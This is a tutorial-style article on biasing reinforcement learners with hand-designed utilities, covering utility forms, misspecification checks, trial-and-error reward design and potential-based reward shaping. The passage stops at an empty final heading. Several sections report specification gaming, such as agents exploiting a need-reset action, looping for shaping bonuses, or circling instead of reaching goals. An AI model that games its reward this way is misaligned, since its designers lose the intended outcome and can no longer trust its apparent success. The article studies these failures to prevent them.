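# Hand-designed utilities as priors for reinforcement learning: how to bias a learner and when it is safe

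## What it means to bias a learner with a hand-designed utility

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Most such programs start with no knowledge of their task and act more or less at random until they learn from the rewards. The designer usually knows a good deal about the task already, for instance that a delivery robot should get closer to its destination and should not stand still for long. The designer can write this knowledge down as a utility, a function that scores states, actions or outcomes, then build a policy that maximises the score and let that policy influence the learner during training. This influence is a bias, meaning that later experience can override it. The method's safety depends on whether experience does override the bias and on what happens in the meantime.

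### The learning problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe by four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. A policy gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each available action. The return is the sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

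Many learners compare actions by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action once and following a given policy afterwards. The part of a learner that estimates Q-values, or the values of states, is called the critic. The critic's estimates are poor early in training, so the learner also has to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy, in which the learner picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated Q-value.

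### Why random behaviour is a poor start

Random exploration is slow when reward arrives only after a long run of correct actions. Suppose a robot must make 20 correct left-or-right turns in a row before it receives any reward. Random turns succeed about once in a million attempts, and each additional turn doubles the expected number of attempts. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that in some decision processes, epsilon-greedy exploration with all Q-values starting at zero needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the task. It also shows that a "guide-policy" that already reaches the important states can reduce this growth to polynomial.

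Not every task is as hard as the bad cases the lower bound describes. In *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, Liu and Brunskill (2018) started from the success of deep reinforcement learning with simple heuristic exploration in many domains, and identified structural properties of a problem that make even a random walk efficient enough. The starting estimates also matter. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) gives an example in which the same epsilon-greedy rule needs polynomially or exponentially many samples, depending on the Q-values it assigns to untried actions. A designer should therefore check whether the plain learner is slow before adding a bias.

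Exploration can be dangerous as well as slow. García and Fernández note that random exploration can lead to states in which the learner damages itself or its surroundings, and that most exploration methods don't account for the risk of an action. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that while the learner is uncertain how the world responds, every interaction is exploratory and may end in catastrophe. This also applies to a utility policy, because its actions depend on the designer's uncertain beliefs about the world.

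A utility policy starts the learner in roughly the right region without requiring a data set or a person on hand. The policy need not be very good. In the survey by García and Fernández, the teacher may be a human or a simple controller, and neither has to be an expert in the task. They also describe the winner of the helicopter control task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition, which seeded its initial population of neural networks with copies of error-free teacher policies. Those teachers were not utility maximisers, however, and a utility policy provides the same benefit only if it visits the states that matter.

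### Utility, task reward and intended objective

The utility, the task reward and the intended objective are easy to confuse. The utility, U, is the function the designer writes by hand to bias the learner. The task reward, R, is the signal the learner ultimately trains to maximise. The intended objective is what the designer wants, and U and R may each capture only part of it.

We keep U apart from R because a reward function both evaluates policies and guides the learner. Expected reward ranks policies, while the learner's estimates of future reward determine what it does next. *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, by Liu, Singh and colleagues, starts from the observation that a reward function has these two roles. A single function need not be best at both. Liu and colleagues gave each agent in a two-agent team its own guidance reward and judged results by the shared objective reward.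 In two simple grid worlds, these teams did better than teams that used the objective reward for both purposes, even when the comparison accounted for the computing time spent learning the guidance. An algorithm adjusted those guidance rewards against the objective reward. A hand-written U has had no such adjustment, so the result shows that separate guidance can help but leaves open whether a particular designer's guidance will.

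The reward R may also be wrong. Syed and Schapire (2007) point out in *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior* that people usually specify rewards by hand and then tweak them until the desired behaviour appears, so it is misleading to treat the reward as necessarily correct. In their example of an automated telephone agent, customers rarely indicate clearly whether a conversation satisfied them, so the designer sets the reward for a satisfying conversation largely by intuition.

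For example, a delivery robot chooses on each trip between a long corridor, a shortcut and waiting. R is 1.0 for the corridor, 0.8 for the shortcut and 0 for waiting. The designer thinks of the shortcut as the efficient route, so they wrote a U that rates it one point above the other two options, which it rates equally. One shortcut trip in 100 causes an accident, but accidents don't affect U or R.

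| Option | Task reward R | Utility U | Accidents per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long corridor | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 0.8 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The utility policy takes the shortcut every time. This U is misspecified in two ways, and training can reveal only one of them. The gap of 0.2 between corridor and shortcut shows up in R once the robot has tried both, so R can correct that error in U. The accidents don't appear in any signal. Training on R leads the robot to the accident-free corridor only because of the particular numbers. If R gave a reward of 1.1 for the shortcut, training on R would reinforce the designer's mistake, and even a perfectly trained robot would keep having accidents.

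### What a utility policy is not

Human demonstrations also bias learners, and much recent work relies on them. A demonstration can reflect considerations that the person could not have put into words, but it covers only the situations that came up. A utility policy can produce an action wherever the designer can compute U, but it reflects only what the designer thought of. Either can hold a learner back once the learner performs better than its guide. *Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance* (2025) uses demonstrations only to perturb the learner's actions during exploration, and it shrinks the perturbation over time so that a learner that has surpassed the demonstrators isn't pulled back toward them.

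A learned reward model is an estimate of what people want, fitted to their choices or behaviour. Its errors come from thin or unrepresentative data and can be hard to locate. A hand-written U can be just as wrong, but anyone can read it. Some current methods don't use the designer's knowledge at all. *Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learner that derives its preference over actions from its replay buffer, the store of its past experience. That preference can reflect only what the learner has already encountered, whereas a designer writes U to supply knowledge before the learner has any experience.

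A fixed safety rule also differs in that it forbids certain actions or states regardless of reward. Such rules suit hard limits that the designer knows in advance, but as *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* notes, designers do not always know which states and actions lead close to a hazard. A utility used as a bias is a poor substitute for such a rule because evidence should be able to override it. If the robot must never enter a certain room, a low score for that room in U does not keep it out once R favours going in.

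### Three meanings of "safe"

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning in which it is important to ensure reasonable performance "and/or" respect for safety constraints, during learning "and/or" deployment. This definition covers several different guarantees, and for a biased learner it helps to name three of them separately.

- Outcome safety: the final policy is no worse than the one the same learner would have reached without the bias.
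- Performance safety: the learner's results during training are no worse than they would have been without the bias.
- Freedom from harm: no serious harm occurs during training.

In practice, experimenters judge outcome and performance by R, because R is what they can measure. R may not capture harm at all.

In the robot example, each of these can hold while the other two fail. Suppose training lasts 500 trips, and an unbiased robot chooses at random for the first 300 and then settles on the corridor. With three options and no noise, a handful of trips would be enough, but 300 represents the long exploration of a realistic task. The table compares this baseline with three ways of biasing the robot.

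| Training | Total R over 500 trips | Expected accidents | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias: 300 random trips, then the corridor | 380 | 1 | Corridor |
| Utility policy for 100 trips, then 300 random trips, then the corridor | 360 | 2 | Corridor |
| Utility policy throughout | 400 | 5 | Shortcut |
| A different U that favours waiting, throughout | 0 | 0 | Waiting |

The temporary bias has outcome safety because the robot ends up with the better route, but the robot loses reward before then and its expected accidents double. The permanent bias has performance safety, since it collects a reward of 400 against the unbiased learner's 380, but it leaves the robot with the inferior route and five expected accidents. A robot that always waits harms nobody but makes no deliveries. The comparison also depends on how slow the unbiased learner is. If that learner had needed only 30 random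 trips, it would have collected 488 over the same period, and the permanent bias would have failed on performance too. Leaving out the bias does not rule out harm either, because the unbiased robot has one expected accident.

The literature has separate guarantees for these properties. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods that guarantee a near-optimal policy at the end of training but allow arbitrarily poor performance along the way, which is outcome safety without performance safety. They bound the total reward that their own method loses during learning, and separately guarantee, with high probability, that every training episode satisfies a safety constraint. The safety guarantee assumes a starting policy that already satisfies the constraint, obtained from data or simulators, and a cost signal, separate from the reward, that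 measures harm. The delivery robot has no such signal and its utility policy causes the accidents, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

Work on conservative exploration instead compares the learner's performance with that of a known baseline policy. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) requires that the learner never do significantly worse than the baseline, and finds the stricter condition of never doing worse at all impossible to achieve. In most of this work, the learner follows the baseline early on to accumulate enough reward to offset possible losses from later exploration. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) tightens the requirement so that expected reward stays close to the baseline's in every episode.

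A designer could use the utility policy as that baseline. The robot would then have to earn not much less than 0.8 per trip, which it would do even if it took the shortcut on every trip. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) distinguishes conservative exploration, which restricts the learning algorithm, from a constrained decision process, which restricts the optimal policy itself through signals that may be unrelated to reward. Only a restriction on the optimal policy could deal with the accidents, and only if somebody recorded them.

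### Where the idea came from

The idea of helping a reinforcement learner from outside is more than thirty years old. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, included teaching among three remedies for slow learning and tested them in a simulated world where an agent had to find food and avoid moving enemies. He also argued that learning faster is safer because the agent is likely to suffer less damage. In the same year, Clouse and Utgoff (1992), in *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an approach that García and Fernández classify as one where the teacher decides when to step in.

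Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, came closer to using hand-written knowledge. An observer wrote advice as short programs, the system inserted these into the learner's neural network, and further training refined them. Good advice raised expected reward no matter when in training the observer gave it. Torrey, Walker and colleagues used the same kind of mechanism to transfer knowledge from one task to another, and stressed that the learner could refine or even discard the advice. Older papers can use "utility" differently. In Lin's work, it means the expected discounted reward that the learner estimates, which is a value in the critic, not a function that a designer writes.

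Syed and Schapire's work is the closest precursor to using a utility as a prior. They treat policies that score well in a rough, hand-specified model of the task as more probable in advance, which is a prior in the Bayesian sense. Much later work uses the word more loosely. In *Soft Action Priors*, Centa and Preux (2022) say their prior is a distribution over actions, similar to a teacher's policy, "rather than a Bayesian prior".

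Few of these studies built a policy by maximising an explicit utility; their teachers were mostly people, controllers, planners or previously trained policies. The results apply most readily to hand-designed utilities where they depend only on what the teacher does, such as which states it reaches and how much reward it earns. They apply less readily where they depend on how the teacher's mistakes arise. A human demonstrator makes scattered mistakes, but a maximiser with a misspecified utility repeats the same mistake on every trip, as the robot does with the shortcut.

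The designer must decide what U scores and how far ahead the utility policy looks when maximising that score. The bias can enter through the reward, the critic's starting estimates, the learner's action probabilities, or actions taken by the utility policy itself. The designer must also choose how strong the bias is and set a schedule or test for withdrawing it. They also need to decide what evidence would show that U is wrong, which protections should hold even if U and R are both wrong, and whether any of the bias should remain after training.

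## Writing the utility and building a policy from it

To write a utility, the designer lists the things that matter in the task, such as deliveries completed, minutes spent or battery charge, decides how to measure each one, and combines the measurements into a single number, U. The formula matters because a policy that maximises U will make it as large as the environment allows, often going well beyond the ordinary cases the designer had in mind.

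### Forms of utility

Suppose the delivery robot has ten hours, and in each hour it can make one delivery, clean one corridor or stand idle. Let d be the number of deliveries and c the number of corridors it cleans. Four common forms of utility lead to four different schedules.

| Form | Example | What a maximiser does |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3d + 2c | 10 deliveries, no cleaning |
| Hard threshold | 1 if d is at least 5, otherwise 0 | Any schedule with at least 5 deliveries |
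| Diminishing returns | 3 ln d + 2 ln c | 6 deliveries, 4 corridors |
| Set point | −(d − 5)² − (c − 3)² | 5 deliveries, 3 corridors, 2 hours idle |

A weighted sum is easy to write, but its maximum tends to lie at an extreme. If cleaning a corridor has two thirds the weight of a delivery, the robot never cleans, because another delivery always adds more. Swapping the two weights would make it clean all the time.

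A hard threshold gives the same score to five deliveries as to ten, and the same score to none as to four. It can also encourage risk-taking. If the robot has made four deliveries and has time for a fifth only by a dangerous route, it takes that route, because failing doesn't lower its score under this U.

With diminishing returns, each extra delivery adds less utility than the one before, so the maximiser spreads its effort. It also becomes more cautious, because five guaranteed deliveries now score higher than an even chance of one or nine. Under the weighted sum, the two options score the same.

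A set-point utility penalises distance from a target in both directions. It is also called homeostatic, after the way a body regulates its temperature. The robot in the table stops work after eight hours because more of either activity would lower its score. But a robot that is unsure whether it has reached the target may keep checking indefinitely unless checking also lowers its score.

A set-point utility has a maximum, and some researchers have proposed such bounded objectives as safer to optimise. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether the bound protects such a signal from exploitation. Agents learned two small grid-world tasks that required them to pick up a key and unlock a door, then reach a goal (DoorKey) or pick up a ball (KeyCorridor). Each agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, grew at every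 step and fell when the matching event occurred. Metoyer defined the agent's drive as the sum of the squared needs and rewarded the agent for reducing it. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so no agent could collect more than 0.75.

Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained the agents on the task reward plus a reward for relieving needs. In DoorKey, PPO solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, it solved the task in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it. The relief reward helped when agents could not reset their needs. In one DoorKey setting, it raised PPO's successes from 11 of 20 runs to 20 of 20. Adding the reset action reduced them to 1 of 20. A penalty of 0.1 per reset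 restored successes to 20 of 20, but a penalty of 0.01 raised them only to 3 of 20.

These agents behaved almost randomly rather than learning to press the reset action constantly, and when needs grew slowly they pressed it less often than a random policy would. Metoyer's untested explanation is that near-random behaviour already collected almost all the available relief, so the rare reward for reaching the goal had little influence. The study covers two small tasks and one learner, and the relief rewards were part of R, so it provides little evidence about a separate utility policy. It does show that capping a score does not protect it from an action that changes the measurement without completing the task.

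### Ways a utility can be wrong

A utility can depart from the intended objective because of wrong weights, a missing term, a poor proxy or a wrong model of the world. With wrong weights, U includes the right attributes but trades them off badly, for instance when the penalty for a collision is so small that arriving early makes up for it. A term is missing when the designer leaves out something they care about, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driving utility that counts progress but ignores the passengers' experience, so the car may accelerate and brake harshly.

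A proxy is a measurement that usually correlates with what the designer wants but can diverge from it. Several of the driving reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined gave the car reward for staying near the centre of its lane. In one racing study, this kept the cars in the middle of the track when a better line was available. If the model of the world is wrong, U may still rate outcomes correctly, but the policy relies on wrong predictions about which actions lead to them. The robot may take a blocked corridor because its map shows the corridor as clear.

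Some errors in a reward appear only when the situation changes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers write a reward with particular scenarios in mind and check that it works there. The paper therefore treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of those scenarios. In one of the paper's examples, a robot's reward depends on a terrain classifier. When the robot meets lava, which the designer never considered, the classifier's output is meaningless, so the reward for crossing the lava is arbitrary and the robot may drive into it.

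Bad behaviour can come from a wrong U or from a policy that maximises U poorly. In a post on specification gaming, where an agent satisfies its task as written but not as intended, DeepMind attributes such behaviour to the task specification rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Metoyer's agents failed because their policy maximised U poorly. To tell the two cases apart, the designer can use U to score both the observed behaviour and the wanted behaviour. If the wanted behaviour scores higher, the problem is in the maximiser, and if it scores lower, the problem is in U.

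Metoyer made this comparison after the experiments, using 200 layouts of each task. An episode that does not solve the task can earn at most 0.75. With the reset action available, the best task-solving route that Metoyer checked earned at least 1.46 on every layout, while the trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7. The best routes included one or two resets and still solved the task, so a better learner would have behaved better, whereas a better maximiser usually behaves worse when U itself is wrong.

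### The cost of a missing term

No designer can list everything they care about, so almost every U has missing terms. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when these omissions do serious damage. In their model, the world has L attributes, and the designer's true utility rises with each of them. Resources are scarce, so the attributes cannot all rise without limit. The designer gives the robot a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L), and the robot keeps increasing it.

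As long as an unmentioned attribute is above its minimum, the robot can then lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. If this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. That need not be disastrous if the minimum is tolerable. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility eventually drops below any given level under two further conditions: moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the robot optimises the proxy.

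Their example is a system that recommends content. True utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, so true utility is 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement at first raises true utility, which reaches 20 when all four equal 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, true utility falls to about 14, although the proxy has risen from 2 to about 14.

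A hand-designed prior may not meet all these assumptions, which require the attributes to compete for the same resources and the robot to keep optimising the same proxy indefinitely. A designer who uses the utility policy only for a limited period may stop while U and the intended objective still improve together, as they did at the start of the example. Limiting the period is less reassuring when U omits a term such as accidents, where one bad step can do lasting damage.

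Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps all the unmentioned attributes constant. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain if the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, but the robot has to protect things that nobody has listed. In the second, the designer keeps revising the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement over short enough intervals, provided the robot wastes no resources. If it might waste them, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

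### From a utility to a policy

The simplest way to turn U into behaviour is to choose actions greedily, one step at a time. The robot predicts the state each available action would lead to, computes U for each of those states, and takes the action with the highest score. This needs only a model of immediate consequences, but it fails when the robot has to accept a lower score for a while to reach a higher one. For example, if U measures closeness to the destination and a wall stands in the way, the robot goes up to the wall and stays there.

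Planning avoids this by looking further ahead. The robot simulates many sequences of actions with a model of the world, adds up U along each one and carries out the first action of the best sequence. It then plans again from wherever it ends up. Mistakes in the model matter more here because the highest-scoring of thousands of simulated routes is likely to be one whose delays or dangers the model underestimates.

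The designer can also train a policy by running a reinforcement learning algorithm in a simulator with U as the reward. The finished policy acts quickly, which helps when planning at every step would take too long. But this method saves effort only if learning from U in the simulator is easier than learning from R directly, and the policy inherits any weakness of the algorithm, as Metoyer's agents did. The designer must also choose a discount factor, γ. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists discounting among the causes of misalignment. With γ = 0.9, for example, a delivery 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of its value, so the policy may ignore it.

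All three methods normally produce a single preferred action. A softened policy instead gives each action a a probability that rises with its utility in the current state s:

π(a | s) = exp(βU(s, a)) / Σ exp(βU(s, b)), where the sum runs over all available actions b.

The number β sets how strongly the policy favours high scores. In the earlier example, U was 1 for the shortcut and 0 for both the corridor and waiting. The robot then takes the shortcut 33% of the time at β = 0, 58% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. This policy maximises expected U plus 1/β times the entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Doubling every value of U has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is meaningful only once the designer has fixed the scale of U. Where consequences take several steps to appear, the designer can replace U(s, a) with a Q-value that treats U as the reward.

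Softening gives every action some probability, so a learner can discover where the ranking by U is wrong. But even actions with very low U keep some probability. For an action to be a million times less likely than the best one, β times the gap in U has to reach about 14. Softening also cannot correct the robot's main mistake, because the shortcut remains the most likely choice at every positive β.

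### Tests before any learning

A designer can find many errors in U before training by comparing how it scores whole trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions). People struggle to score trajectories consistently, but they can often say which of two is better. Knox and colleagues used such comparisons in a set of eight sanity checks that they applied to published research on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving.

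They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, and presumed that any reasonable group of people would prefer the parked car. They could calculate the total reward in both cases for nine of the reward functions in their sample, and seven of those gave the crash a higher total. This happens when the rewards for progress before the crash outweigh the penalty for crashing.

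A utility can rank these outcomes correctly and still accept far too much risk. To check this, the designer computes the crash probability q at which U is indifferent between driving and staying parked. If G is the total utility of a trajectory, then

q = (G(success) − G(parked)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives an example in which success scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. The outcomes are ranked sensibly, but q is 10/60, so driving has a higher expected utility than staying parked even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. Lowering q to one in 10,000 would require a crash score of about −100,000.

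None of the nine driving rewards passed this test. Knox and colleagues found that even under the strictest, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 and still count as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply. The calculation also left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. The audit therefore shows what these rewards imply as written, and describes research practice up to about 2021.

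A severe collision penalty may teach a learner never to drive. Knox and colleagues say designers can avoid this with a good starting policy, or with a temporary collision penalty that starts small and grows to its proper size. A utility policy could be the starting policy, so the designer need not weaken the penalty in R to get the car moving.

The designer should also search for behaviour that scores highly and is plainly bad. A typical example is an agent that moves in circles to collect a reward for progress on every lap. To find such cases, the designer can have the strongest available planner maximise U in simulation and then inspect its best trajectories. Knox and colleagues suggest changing each suspicious trajectory just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then scoring it again. If the score drops, U probably encourages that behaviour. These checks take a lot of work in complicated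 domains. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other framework for validating driving rewards and judged it impractical to search for unintended incentives by hand. It suggested generating critical scenarios automatically as a first step towards a replacement.

Finally, the designer should run the utility policy without the learner and record the R it earns and any harm it causes. A random policy and a policy that does nothing are useful baselines. The utility policy's R also helps determine how long it should act during training. Detecting rare harms takes many trials. If the robot has an accident on one in 100 shortcut trips on average, it still has a 37% chance of completing 100 trips without one, and it needs about 300 accident-free trips before a risk that high becomes unlikely.

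### Tuning a utility by trial and error

All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward by trial and error until a trained agent behaved well. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied the results of this practice with 30 people who had experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students. Each had an hour to design a reward for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and its task was to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants set the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

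Booth and colleagues computed the optimal policy for each submitted reward directly, so a weak learner could not have caused a failure. They found that 53% of the participants had written a reward whose optimal policy failed at the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, because the agent collects 0.3 at every step, while a trip to the food risks the penalties for thirst. The reward looks reasonable as a rating of how pleasant each state is, and most participants rated states in this way. Only 30% remarked on how the rewards would add up over time.

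The participants also tended to fit their rewards to a particular learner. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier arrangements, and found that 15 had earlier rejected a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment with 5,196 reward functions, the ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost uncorrelated with the ranking at 0.8. These results come from one simple grid world, and participants had only an hour, but a harder task would give designers more opportunities for the same mistakes. A designer who tunes U by watching one learner should expect to repeat the tests after changing the learner.

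Researchers later looked for feedback that does not require training an agent after every change. Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a reward function's ranking of trajectories with a person's ranking. If there are no ties, it equals the fraction of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the fraction on which they disagree. The person can also rank gambles, such as a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing, so the coefficient can detect some errors in how the reward function treats risk. It can detect only errors that affect how the sampled pairs are ranked.

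Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who adjusted eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time otherwise. The groups had only six and five members, and the standard errors were close to 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The task still took many adjustments, about 44 per person with the coefficient and 50 without.

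Trial and error is less objectionable for U than for R. Knox and colleagues accept it for rewards that only guide learning, because changing the guidance doesn't change the task. They ask designers to define the guidance separately from the true reward and to report results on both. None of the eight papers they examined closely that used such guidance described this separation. They also cite a standard textbook's advice to put knowledge about how to behave in the learner's initial policy or initial value estimates, and to use the reward to measure only what the designer wants the learner to achieve.

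## Putting the utility into the reward or the value estimates

A designer can add U to the task reward R and train the learner on the sum, without needing a separate utility policy. But the sum defines a new task, and the best policy for that task may be a bad one for the original.

### How a bonus changes the best policy

Suppose the delivery robot receives a task reward of 1 for reaching its destination, which ends the trip, and 0 for every other step, with a discount factor of 0.9. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 each time the robot enters the zone beside the destination. The robot starts just outside this zone. If it enters the zone and then finishes, its return is 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.20. If it steps in and out of the zone forever, it collects the bonus on every second step and its return is 0.3/(1 − 0.81) = 1.58, so the best policy is now to keep doing this and never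 make the delivery.

In this example, any bonus above about 0.21 makes looping the better choice. The limit falls as the discount factor rises, and is only about 0.02 at a discount factor of 0.99. A designer could keep the bonus below the limit, but would have to know about every loop in the environment.

Learners do find such loops. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021, *Policy invariant explicit shaping*). Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot that gets a bonus for reaching the ball, then "vibrates" beside it and never tries to score. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the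 problem on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. They gave the learner a bonus for every move right or down, and its performance got worse as training went on.

### Paying for progress instead

Ng, Harada and Russell solved this problem in 1999 with potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the learner receives an extra reward for each move from s to s′:

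F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In potential-based shaping, the learner gains reward by moving to a state with a higher potential Φ and loses that reward when it leaves. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with direct shaping, which rewards the current value of Φ rather than an improvement in it.

To see why this preserves the best policy, take any sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

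[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) vanishes if the final state has a potential of zero, or if the task continues forever and the potentials are bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which doesn't depend on what the learner did. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

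In the robot example, let Φ be 1/3 in the zone and 0 everywhere else. Entering the zone still earns a bonus of 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, but leaving it now brings a penalty of 1/3. The penalty comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, which exactly cancels the bonus.

| Reward used in training | Return for finishing | Return for looping forever |
|---|---|---|
| R alone | 0.90 | 0 |
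| R plus 0.3 per entry | 1.20 | 1.58 |
| R plus potential-based shaping | 0.90 | 0 |

If the designer omits the discount factor and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, every loop yields a small net gain, and a potential above about 2.1 in the zone makes looping the best policy again.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives a second proof. Subtracting Φ(s) from the optimal Q-values of the original task produces numbers that satisfy the equation for optimal Q-values in the shaped task. The same relation holds for the Q-values of any fixed policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal in one task is nearly optimal in the other. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that Ng and his co-authors also proved that the potential-based form is necessary when the designer doesn't know how the environment responds to actions. Any other kind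 of shaping reward changes the best policy in at least one environment.

### Conditions and the choice of potential

The proof requires a potential of zero wherever an episode ends. Suppose the robot could also end its trip at a charging station one step away, which earns no reward under R, and the designer gave the station a potential of 1.2. Driving there would earn 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and no later step would subtract it. Since a delivery is worth only 0.90, the robot would drive to the charging station instead of making the delivery.

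Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential must also be zero when training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. If there is no discounting, the proof in Klassen's slides also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state.

A designer with a utility U that scores states can use U, or a multiple of it, as Φ. The theorem holds however bad U is, but U may not help much. A useful potential estimates how much task reward the learner can still earn from a state, which differs from how pleasant or promising the state looks by itself. If Φ equals the optimal state values, an optimal action has an expected shaped reward of zero and a worse action has a negative one, so the learner could choose well by looking one step ahead.

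Ng and his co-authors built such an estimate by hand for a grid where each step gives a reward of -1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. They reasoned that each attempted step toward the goal brings the agent about 0.8 squares closer, so they set Φ to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent had to collect flags in order, and they multiplied the estimated length of the trip by the fraction of subgoals remaining.

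The guarantee concerns R and not the intended objective, so shaping leaves any mistake in R uncorrected.

### The same bias through starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a learner can get the same effect without any extra reward. It compares two learners that use Q-learning, an algorithm that stores a Q-value for every state and action and moves it a little towards a new estimate after each step. One learner receives potential-based shaping rewards, while the other receives only R but has Φ(s) added to its initial Q-values.

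When both learners go through the same experience, the shaped learner's correction to a Q-value contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because of the extra reward. The other learner's correction contains the same two terms because of its starting values. The corrections are therefore equal at every step, and the two sets of Q-values always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so it doesn't affect a learner that chooses actions by comparing their Q-values. Greedy and epsilon-greedy learners do this, as do learners that use the softened choice rule from the previous section.

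For a learner that stores its Q-values in a table, Wiewiora therefore recommends simply setting the starting values. The designer cannot easily set a neural network's initial output for every state, so shaping rewards may be more practical there. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for exact equivalence unrealistically strict, because they require both learners to receive the same sequence of samples.

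The equivalence also shows that the bias fades only for actions the learner tries, as experience gradually overwrites their starting values. Suppose Φ gives a starting value of 1 to an action that ends the trip and has a true value of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each attempt removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the robot needs 22 attempts to bring the estimate below 0.1. Harmless attempts only waste time, but if the action can cause an accident, the robot risks one on each attempt it needs to correct the designer's mistake.

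### Why an unchanged optimum can still be hard to learn

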